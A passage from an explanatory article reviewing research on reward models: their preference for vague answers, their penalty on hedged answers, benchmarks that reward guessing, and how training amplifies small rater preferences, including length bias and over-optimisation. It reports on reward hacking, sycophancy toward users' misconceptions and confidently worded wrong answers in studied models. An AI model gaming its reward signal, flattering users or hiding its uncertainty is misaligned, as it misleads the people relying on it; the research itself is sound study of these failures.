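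Four reward models scored the pairs. They ranged from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same public dataset, Skywork. Three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also judged the pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict.

The human judges mostly chose the specific version, but the reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, so they matched people slightly less often than a coin toss would. The AI graders also leaned towards vague answers more than people did. Vagueness and length were the two features on which the graders differed most from the human judges.

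In the published example, the question is how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The specific answer discusses particular types of model and what researchers have trained them to recognise. The vague one calls the subject "a multifaceted research area" and lists its objectives, data, methods, applications and challenges without describing any of them. People preferred the specific answer, but the reward model gave the vague one a higher score.

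The researchers also calculated how a judge's choice between two answers correlated with how much more of a feature one answer contained than the other. Averaged across all five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of a feature, and the reward model was clearly more likely to. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but that compares only the sizes of the two correlations and leaves out their opposite signs. Because both figures are averages over five quite different features, neither measures the effect of vagueness alone.

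If people reject vague answers but a reward model prefers them, it is too simple to blame vague chatbots on raters who reward vagueness, and retraining the raters might not fix the problem. However, the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary raters than it first appears, and the training data for these reward models came mostly from machines.

### Who judged the pairs, and who labelled the data

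Paid participants on the research platform Prolific judged the pairs for the other four features. The vagueness pairs often required specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged them. They knew the field and what the study was about, and could probably recognise a deliberately vague rewrite. A hurried rater with no background in language processing might prefer the broad overview.

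The three had an agreement score of 85.7% on vagueness, the highest for any feature. The researchers removed ties and fully split votes, then counted a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. The lowest possible score was therefore 67%, and three people choosing between the versions at random would average 75%. A score of 85.7% means that the three were unanimous on about 57% of the remaining pairs.

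The choice of questions also limits what the result shows. Someone who asks how researchers have studied a topic may want a survey, but the specific answer concentrates on the single most relevant aspect. The answers in each pair therefore differ in breadth as well as in vagueness. Preferring the broader answer is easier to defend here than it would be for the baker, or for someone asking why their tax refund is late.

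Formatting may also have affected the results. In the published example, the vague answer lists its topics under labelled headings, while the specific answer is continuous prose. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested list formatting separately, the models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs. If many of the vague answers were formatted as lists, some of the apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists. Counting headings and bullet points in the 100 pairs would show how serious this problem is.

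The sample is also small. For a single model judging 100 pairs, a 61% preference has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the low end of the range is barely above an even split. Averaging four models narrows the margin only somewhat, because they judged the same pairs and were trained on the same data.

That data is the most important limit on what the experiment can show about raters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled about 82,000 pairs from public datasets for *Skywork-Reward*. One source is *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), which contains pairs for training AI judges to reject polished answers with serious errors. Others are WildGuardMix, which covers safety, and Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the answers.

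| Part of the data | Pairs | Share | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People's scores for helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | Human safety labels and a fixed rule |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM, another reward model |

People supplied at most 17% of the labels. Even that is generous, because the rule for WildGuardMix was simply that refusing beats complying when the request is harmful and complying beats refusing when it isn't. Only the HelpSteer2 labels, 8.8% of the total, come from people judging how helpful an answer was. For nearly three quarters of the pairs, ArmoRM scored five answers to a prompt, and the dataset's creators paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. (The reward models in the vagueness test used version 0.2 of the collection, so the exact shares may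 differ slightly.)

Bharadwaj and colleagues nevertheless call the winning answers in this data human-chosen. They examined 2,500 of its pairs to find the source of the models' preferences. When only one of the two answers used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, which could well train a model to favor lists. They give no similar figure for vagueness, but they report that the link between vagueness and winning was about the same in the training data as in their own judgements. By their measure, then, the models came to prefer vagueness even though the labels didn't reward it.

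That measure is rough because GPT-4o decided which training answers were vague, using a prompt that asked for a yes or no without defining "vague". If the measure is even approximately right, the reward models picked up their preference for vague answers indirectly. They may have learned to reward a quality that often accompanies good answers, such as covering many aspects of a topic, and then given vague answers higher scores for having it.

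The OffsetBias pairs might also contribute. In many of them, the losing answer looks detailed and authoritative but contains an error or answers a different question. A reward model that can't identify the error could learn to penalize detail instead. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by training one reward model with those 8,504 pairs and another without them, then comparing their skews. The pairs couldn't be the whole explanation, since the commercial AI graders also leaned towards vague answers and presumably learned this preference from other data.

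A reward model's choices on fixed pairs also don't determine what a language model will write after training against it. Skew measures how often the vague version scored higher, but not by how much. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different language models, because training responds to the size of the scores. The language model may also write answers very different from those in the test.

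The experiment shows that reward models can score vague answers higher even when three knowledgeable people don't prefer them, but it doesn't rule out that raters reward vague answers elsewhere. To find out what ordinary raters prefer, someone would have to give similar pairs, on everyday questions and with matching formats, to paid raters working under their usual time limits.

### What people reward besides substance

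The largest recent study of people's ratings gives little sign that raters reward specific facts as such. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 for the PRISM dataset. They compared answers to the same prompt and measured twelve features of each, including information density, which they defined as the count of numbers and capitalised words (not counting the first word of a sentence) per 100 words. A typical increase in density went with a rating 0.51 points lower, with the other features held constant. A typical increase in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher.

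The participants did ask for detail. The researchers coded the written feedback automatically and found that 32% of participants had praised an answer for being detailed or informative, and 24% had asked at least once for something longer or more detailed. The second group included participants who complained that an answer was too vague or generic. The researchers checked the coding by hand and found that it had missed most such requests, so the 24% figure is probably low.

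People can want detail even if they don't reward density. Density is measured per 100 words, so a longer answer with the same density contains more facts, and some of the credit for those facts would show up as credit for length. The measure is also crude, because it misses specific advice such as "Wait until the dough has grown by at least half", which has no capital letters or digits after the first word. Density did little to predict whether participants thought an answer was factual and informative. Length predicted this better, which suggests that a long answer can seem informative whatever it contains.

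The average also hides differences between people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that people differ consistently in how much weight they give density, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. For a typical increase in density, someone one standard deviation above the average would add about 2 points, and someone one standard deviation below would subtract about 3. A second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm this. If the estimate is right, some raters reward names and numbers while others mark them down, and a reward model trained on everyone's choices would learn almost no preference either way. Pooling raters' choices would need this kind of disagreement to favor generic answers, but the study didn't test whether generic answers benefit.

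Raters may also prefer answers that sound familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that raters tend to favour answers to which a language model assigns a higher probability before preference training, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicted those raters perfectly would also favour conventional answers. This could help generic answers, since a standard list of baking tips is more conventional than a diagnosis based on an 18 °C kitchen. But a conventional answer can also be precise, such as the boiling point of water.

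Comparisons between two generic answers may provide even less information. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that greetings and routine factual exchanges often produce non-attitudes, ratings with no opinion behind them. They suggest filtering out such material or asking only whether a reply is acceptable, and giving raters a "cannot judge" option. Otherwise a developer may collect thousands of near-random choices between bland replies, which don't train a reward model to penalize blandness.

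### AI judges that prefer the specific answer

In several tests, AI judges favored detailed answers, the opposite of the vagueness result. Park and colleagues collected cases in which judge models chose a wrong answer over a right one, looked for what the wrong answers had in common, and tested each suspected cause on further examples. One of the six tendencies they identified was a concreteness bias. The judges gave more credit to answers with specific details, such as numbers, technical terms and citations of authoritative sources, even when those answers were wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes an AI grader that similarly put detailed elaboration ahead of factual correctness.

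These results fit the first row of the earlier table. A judge that misses every error has no reason to penalize specific claims, so its usual preference for detail decides the comparison. Anthropic's crowdworkers did much the same when they preferred replies with dead web links. The test cases also differ from the vagueness pairs, because Park and colleagues deliberately chose specific answers that were wrong. Their whole benchmark has only 80 cases across the six tendencies.

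The reward models' preference for the vague version in the main test is harder to explain. Nobody planted errors in the specific answers, and these models can't look anything up. If vague answers won because they were hard to fault, people, GPT-4 or ArmoRM must have done the fault-finding earlier, when they labelled the training data. A simpler possibility is that judges respond to signs of quality that take no checking, such as a citation or a sweeping overview with many headings. The same judge could then overrate a falsely precise answer in one test and an empty one in the next.

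Two other results bear loosely on generic answers. Park and colleagues also found that judges favoured familiar knowledge, such as the usual account of a well-known idiom, over a reply that did exactly what the prompt asked. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) separated a reward model's internal activity into thousands of features to find out which ones raised its scores. These included one for general advice about technology, science and practical matters, one for supportive stock phrases, such as offers to help with something else, and one for mathematical reasoning. This doesn't show that general advice scores higher than specific advice, because the general-advice feature may simply pick out a subject on which good answers are common.

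If AI judges do prefer familiar writing, preference training may not be the main reason. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that the training a model receives after its initial training on web text makes its own writing more predictable, but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that writes formulaic answers will also reward formulaic answers from other models.

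Larger language models, at least, don't seem to start out vague. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) compared the probabilities models assigned to two completions of a sentence, one specific but wrong and the other generic but correct. Smaller models favoured the generic completion, while larger ones overwhelmingly favoured the wrong specific one. The paper suggests this is because text on the web, such as news and encyclopedia articles, is written to inform and is usually specific. If so, large models would tend to give confident wrong details before chatbot training. The experiment measured only the probability of short completions and involved no raters or reward models, so it can't show when in training a chatbot becomes vague.

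## Why answers that state their uncertainty are marked down

Reward models tend to score vague answers too high and answers that admit doubt too low. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" is specific enough for anyone to check. Yet in most tests, reward models score it below the same claim without the caveat, and often below a flat statement that the answer is 15. People's recorded choices lean the same way, but much less strongly.

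### Reward models and admissions of doubt

In an early test, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They paired questions about the capitals of countries with the opening words of a reply. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average. Openings that stressed certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", scored 0.82, and openings that expressed uncertainty scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and uncertain openings would mean that raters pick the plain one more than 99% of the time. Stressing certainty also lowered the score by about 3 points, so the reward model didn't simply favour confidence.

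These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one older reward model, and the openings contained no answers, so they don't measure how a correct but hedged answer would score against a confident wrong one.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested that question more directly by expressing confidence in numbers instead of words. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to the end of each answer. The models they tested included ArmoRM, which had picked the winners in nearly three quarters of the Skywork data.

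When two copies of the same good answer differed only in their confidence scores, ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. It also favored the high-confidence copy of the worse answer, where high confidence is less warranted, by 2,598 to 374. ArmoRM chose the worse answer in 8% of pairs without confidence scores, and in 59% when the worse answer came with high confidence and the better one with low confidence. The effect was smaller for a model trained by DPO, which serves as its own implicit reward model. Its share of wrong choices rose from 25% to 36%.

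Chatbots rarely end their answers with a number like this, so the experiment is weak evidence about phrases such as "I think". In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested such a phrase on complete answers, using newer reward models. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four sets of maths, general knowledge and reasoning questions with known answers. In their view, a reward model that can do the task should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. OpenAI's Model Spec uses the same order, with "no answer" between the two hedged answers.

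The five reward models mostly departed from it. Each range in the table gives a model's lowest and highest results across the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 27–39% | 32–46% | 9.4 |
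| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 24–32% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 47–63% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 35–78% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27–67% | 27.1 |

Accuracy here means how often the right answer outscores a wrong one. The average loss across the five models is 22.6 percentage points (the paper's text gives it as a percentage, but the breakdown by model shows it is in points). Averaged over models and question sets, a hedged right answer beat a direct wrong one only about 44% of the time, which implies about 66% without the hedge. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the direct wrong answer won more often than the hedged right one. When both answers were wrong, the direct version won more often in all but one combination.

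DeBERTa, the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested, has the smallest penalty. But it performs no better than chance on the maths questions, so it had little accuracy to lose. The four newer models are much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they lose between 23 and 31 points.

The preference for directness also depended little on whether the doubt was warranted. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether a reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the direct version of the right answer to the hedged version 99.8% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly and 98.7% of the time when it hadn't. A reward model that used hedges sensibly would penalize them less on the questions it gets wrong.

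The experiment tested one stock phrase attached to short answers. A reward model might penalize a hedge less if it states a specific doubt, like the hedges in the well-calibrated reply to the baker.

### How much of the penalty comes from raters

Zhou and colleagues also searched the four datasets behind the OpenAssistant reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts, at 2.72% compared with 2.95%. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe a bias against uncertainty rather than for certainty. Plain wording, with neither kind of expression, did best, as it had with the reward model.

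This bias is small. Every comparison has one chosen text and one rejected text, so the shares imply that a text expressing uncertainty won about 47% of the time. In Bradley-Terry terms, that is a gap of about 0.12 points, against 5.9 in the reward model's scores. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers hedges anywhere in a full text and the second covers bare openings. Movva and colleagues found a larger effect in Anthropic's early data, one of the four datasets, where answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected won 14 percentage points less often. That is still a gap of only about 0.6, and it reflects evasive answers as well as uncertain ones.

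The reward model may therefore have exaggerated raters' mild dislike of hedging. Or, if weaker answers tend to contain more hedges, raters who care only about quality will reject hedged answers more often, and the model may have learned to treat hedges as a sign of a bad answer. Counting phrases in chosen and rejected texts can't show which of these happened. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so some of the choices may not have been made by people.

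Raters can favour confident wording without meaning to, because it makes errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used language models to write answers in more and less assertive styles, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers.

In the earlier calculation about the dense loaf, the specific answer lost narrowly when the rater's detection rate was 50%. If firmer wording lowered that rate to 36%, the answer would tie without being any more accurate.

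A hedge probably has the opposite effect, because it prompts the reader to check. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States trivia questions about obscure capitals, along with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked them to choose between relying on the AI and looking up the answer later. They relied on the AI about 90% of the time when the opening stressed certainty, and almost as often when it was plain. When the opening expressed uncertainty, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. The participants weren't rating answers, but if raters behave similarly, they will check the hedged answer and accept the plain one without checking, even when both contain the same mistake.

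Misplaced confidence harmed users more than misplaced doubt did. In another version of the game, new participants learned after each of 50 rounds whether the AI had been right. In the first 20 rounds, one group saw five confident wrong answers and another saw five hedged right ones. In the remaining rounds, the AI's wording matched its accuracy for both groups. The group that had seen confident wrong answers then made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the group that had seen hedged right ones.

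### Right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar incentive that arises without human raters. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should guess. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would be the better reply.

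In general, if an error costs $L$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, a guess earns $p - L(1-p)$. That is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With no penalty, guessing is worthwhile at any confidence above zero.

When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. The birthday is in autumn, so "Sometime in autumn" would have been true, but right-or-wrong grading would presumably have scored it no higher than a wrong date. This kind of grading therefore discourages vagueness as well as admissions of ignorance, whereas preference data for open-ended advice doesn't reliably discourage vagueness.

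The incentive has less effect on wording. A grader that checks only for the correct date would probably give full marks to "I think it's…" followed by that date. So the incentive better explains why models answer when they should abstain than why their answers sound so sure.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has an AI grader score answers from 1 to 10, and its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Benchmarks normally test a model after training, but developers use the results to decide which training methods to keep. The same arithmetic applies during training when a program rewards right answers and gives nothing for any other response.

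A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how this can count against a method that reduces errors. Four leading models from late 2025 answered 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers then added a simple check in which the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The table gives each model's results without the check and then with it.

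| Model | Share of questions answered correctly | Average score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The difference between the two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check reduced this share from 44% to 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

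Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can decide whether a guess is worth the risk. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. But stating the rule alone didn't make the models cautious enough. At penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

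### How current models word their mistakes

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight (downloadable) models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and one with its key reference missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference was too small to help a reader much. Unhedged answers were wrong 40% of the time, and hedged answers 64%. The models scored 0.56 on a measure of how well wording separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

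When the key reference was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34% of the time. Otherwise they guessed what the question meant, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Fewer than 6% of the guesses mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

These figures probably don't apply exactly to the strongest commercial models, which the study left out. The researchers also used the lowest available reasoning settings and told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged caveats. They didn't count "likely" and "generally" as hedges, so 75.3% overstates the share of wrong answers with no softening.

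Under the rubric, a request for clarification counted as an abstention, but the two raters often marked such requests as incorrect answers. They both did this so consistently that their agreement looked excellent, and the researchers later had to correct 247 labels. The raters had unintentionally applied the same rule as the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

Telling a model to hedge doesn't solve the problem and can make its answers emptier. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave 40 questions to two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked each question with and without an instruction to avoid definitive claims and use words such as "may" and "might". GPT-4o compared the two answers and rated how thoroughly each covered the subject. The instruction lowered the ratings by 26.4% for Llama and 26.8%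 for Qwen.

Forbidding commas also lowered the ratings, by 31% and 71%, and demanding a professional tone lowered them by 13% and 20%, so hedging may not be the specific cause. Potraghloo and colleagues argue that chatbot training ties thorough answers to a few familiar templates, so almost any restriction on style can make a model give shorter replies with less content. GPT-4o might also have marked down the hedged wording itself. Human evaluators confirmed that answers lost content under the bans on commas and other features, but they didn't judge answers written under the hedging instruction.

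That instruction also applied to every claim, however well established. A company's legal department might request such blanket caution, which differs from having a model mark which of its claims are doubtful.

### How a model can hedge too much and too little

People complain about over-hedged answers even though reward models penalise hedges, graders reward guesses and models rarely flag their mistakes. Part of the explanation is that the same model can hedge right answers and fail to hedge wrong ones. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the models hedged 8.2% of their right answers to complete questions and left about three quarters of their wrong answers unhedged. Adding or removing hedges across the board would reduce one fault and worsen the other.

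The rest of the explanation is an interpretation that fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Raters left to their own judgement mildly prefer answers without hedges, but instructions can reverse that preference. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this had happened when OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward epistemic humility. If a reward model then learns to reward cautious wording whether or not it is justified, the language model will hedge on easy questions. A company that gave similar raters different instructions, or none about uncertainty, could get an overconfident model.

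A specific claim risks a visible error, and a hedge draws attention to that risk. A vague answer avoids both penalties because it makes no commitment and admits no doubt. In the baker example, the specific answer scored 0.14 points lower than the vague one when the rater spotted half of all errors. Adding "I'm not sure" to the specific answer would lower its score by another 0.12 points if raters penalise hedges as much as Zhou and colleagues' counts imply. This assumes that a warning doesn't make raters more forgiving when they find an error. If it does, the hedged answer could score highest.

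Some unnecessary hedging could instead be left over from earlier training, with preference training having removed only part of it. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty before RLHF, and that the balance reversed afterwards. If the remaining hedging does come from earlier training, changing the rater instructions would do little about its original cause.

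The experiment suggested earlier for InstructGPT, in which only half of the raters get the instruction about humility, could be extended to test this interpretation. It would need easy and hard questions with known answers, each paired with a direct, a hedged and a vague reply. On the hard questions, some of the specific claims would be wrong. If the interpretation is right, raters without the instruction should mark down hedged replies even when the claim is doubtful, and they should prefer vague replies to hedged ones mainly on questions where specific claims are often wrong.

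The instructed raters' choices on the easy questions would be the most informative. If they reward hedges there too, the instruction is distorting their judgement. If they reward hedges only on the hard questions, they are applying the instruction as intended, and researchers should look for the cause in the reward model. Training a separate reward model on each group's choices, then testing both on new easy questions, would show whether the models had learned when a hedge is justified or only how to recognise one.

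## How training turns a slight preference into a habit

Suppose raters pick the vague answer over the specific one 55% of the time. A language model that copied their choices would give vague answers 55% of the time. A model trained against a reward model built from those choices can end up giving vague answers almost every time, because training favours the higher-scoring answer even when it scores only slightly better on average.

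### From 55% to 88%

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% win rate corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.2 points. The training objective weighs that gap against the drift penalty $\beta$. If the two styles are otherwise alike, the odds of a vague answer under its exact solution are

$$\frac{\pi(\text{vague})}{\pi(\text{specific})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{vague})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{specific})} \times e^{0.2/\beta}$$

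With $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is $e^2$, about 7.4. A model that started out vague half the time (odds of 1 to 1) now has odds of 7.4 to 1, so it is vague 88% of the time.

Dividing the gap by 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, and $(55/45)^{10}$ is about 7.4. With a penalty of 1, the model would reproduce the raters' 55% exactly.

The penalty also explains why the model stops at 88%. Going from 50% to 88% raises the average score by 0.076 points and the penalty by 0.033. Going from 88% to 100% would raise the score by only another 0.024 points and the penalty by another 0.037.

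| Drift penalty | Odds multiplied by | Vague 50% of the time at first | Vague 10% at first | Vague 1% at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.04 | 148 | 99% | 94% | 60% |

The reward model here predicts the raters perfectly, but the style that wins 45% of their comparisons almost disappears when the penalty is small.

Training amplifies a slight preference against vague answers just as strongly. If raters chose the vague answer 45% of the time, training with a penalty of 0.1 would cut its use from 50% to 12%. Small changes in how raters work can therefore have large effects on the model. In the earlier example of the dense loaf, the specific answer won 60% of comparisons when the rater spotted no errors and 46% when the rater spotted half of them. If the model initially gave each answer half the time, training would raise its use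 of the specific answer to 98% in the first case and lower it to less than 20% in the second.

The calculation is an idealisation. Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty, so a penalty of 0.1 means nothing without the scale of the scores. Real training runs only approximate the exact solution. The calculation also gives every vague answer the same score, whereas real scores vary a lot within each style.

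*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that when scores vary, light training pressure makes a trait more common if answers with the trait score higher on average than answers without it. Under heavy pressure, the highest scores matter most, so a few exceptional answers can reverse the direction of the change. The paper also proves that the change shrinks towards zero when the starting model almost never, or almost always, shows the trait.

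### When the score rises and quality falls

Amplification makes a style more common but doesn't necessarily make answers worse. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further training still raises the reward model's score but lowers real quality. Early in training, the highest-scoring answers tend to be better because the reward model scores ordinary text fairly accurately. Later, the language model produces answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

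The standard measurements come from a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises and extends. Gao's team used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model on its choices, and optimised answers against the second one. As the optimised model moved away from the starting model, the gold score first rose and then fell. The early gain grew with the square root of the distance between the two models (measured by the same divergence as in the drift penalty), so doubling the gain took four times the distance.

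Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data to the picture. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted distance of $K$, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

A developer should therefore let the model drift only about as far as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because going further risks over-optimisation. The logarithm also means that extra data helps slowly. By this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a tenth. The formula closely fitted experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on its choices.

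This research deals with a reward model that has learned its judge's preferences imperfectly, so it can't detect a fault in the preferences themselves. If the gold model scored vague answers higher, the experiment would record a vaguer language model as an improvement, and 300,000 more comparisons would only make the reward model match that preference more accurately. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but each round helps less than the one before.

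An imperfect reward model doesn't always lead to a rise and then a fall, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the one with the highest score does no harm. The damage depends on which answers the errors move up the ranking.

### Length, the best-measured case

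In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked answer length from preference data to trained models. They used three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by votes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote better and worse replies on instruction. Lengths in the table are in tokens.

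| Dataset | How often the longer answer won | Average length before and after training | Share of the score gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 98% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 47% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 73% |

The researchers calculated the last column by comparing scores within groups of answers of similar length. On WebGPT, the average reward model score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so almost all of the gain in score came from writing longer answers.

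Raters' preference for length was weakest in WebGPT, but the effect was strongest there, so their choices alone can't explain the result. The reward model exaggerated the preference. Its scores for different answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. It predicted the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, not much better than the 55.7% from always picking the longer one. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favored the longer answer. Stack's answers were already close to the maximum length, which probably explains some of its smaller share.

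Tripling the drift penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12, kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens. But length still accounted for about 85% of the smaller gain, and answers on the other two datasets stayed about as long as before.

Longer answers weren't necessarily emptier. The researchers trained models with a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, AI graders preferred these models' answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the real reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. A preference for length among the graders can explain at most part of this, because when the researchers had the starting RLCD model write eight answers and kept the longest, these were even longer than the length-trained model's but won only 52% of the time. Training for length seems to have made the models add some real description.

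Several newer reward models no longer favour long answers. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school maths problems, in versions of about 170 and 480 words, and compared each with a wrong answer of ordinary length. The older DeBERTa reward model did no better than chance with the short correct answers but often chose the long ones. The newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the bias towards length. A language model trained heavily on these newer models' scores would presumably give shorter answers, even to questions that need long ones.

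### Flattery, from raters to ChatGPT

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early helpfulness data for signs of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of those choices. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also rewarded truthfulness.

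The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a reply that agreed with the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. However, the sycophantic replies were the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections contained no explanation, so the comparison measured persuasive detail as well as agreement. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, though for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

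Training had mixed effects on sycophancy, although by the simple calculation a 56% preference should have made it much more common. Sharma and colleagues measured whether a model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. This became rarer when they had a model write up to 32 answers and kept the one the Claude 2 reward model scored highest, but more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The reward model scores many things besides agreement, and training can increase or reduce agreement along with them. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

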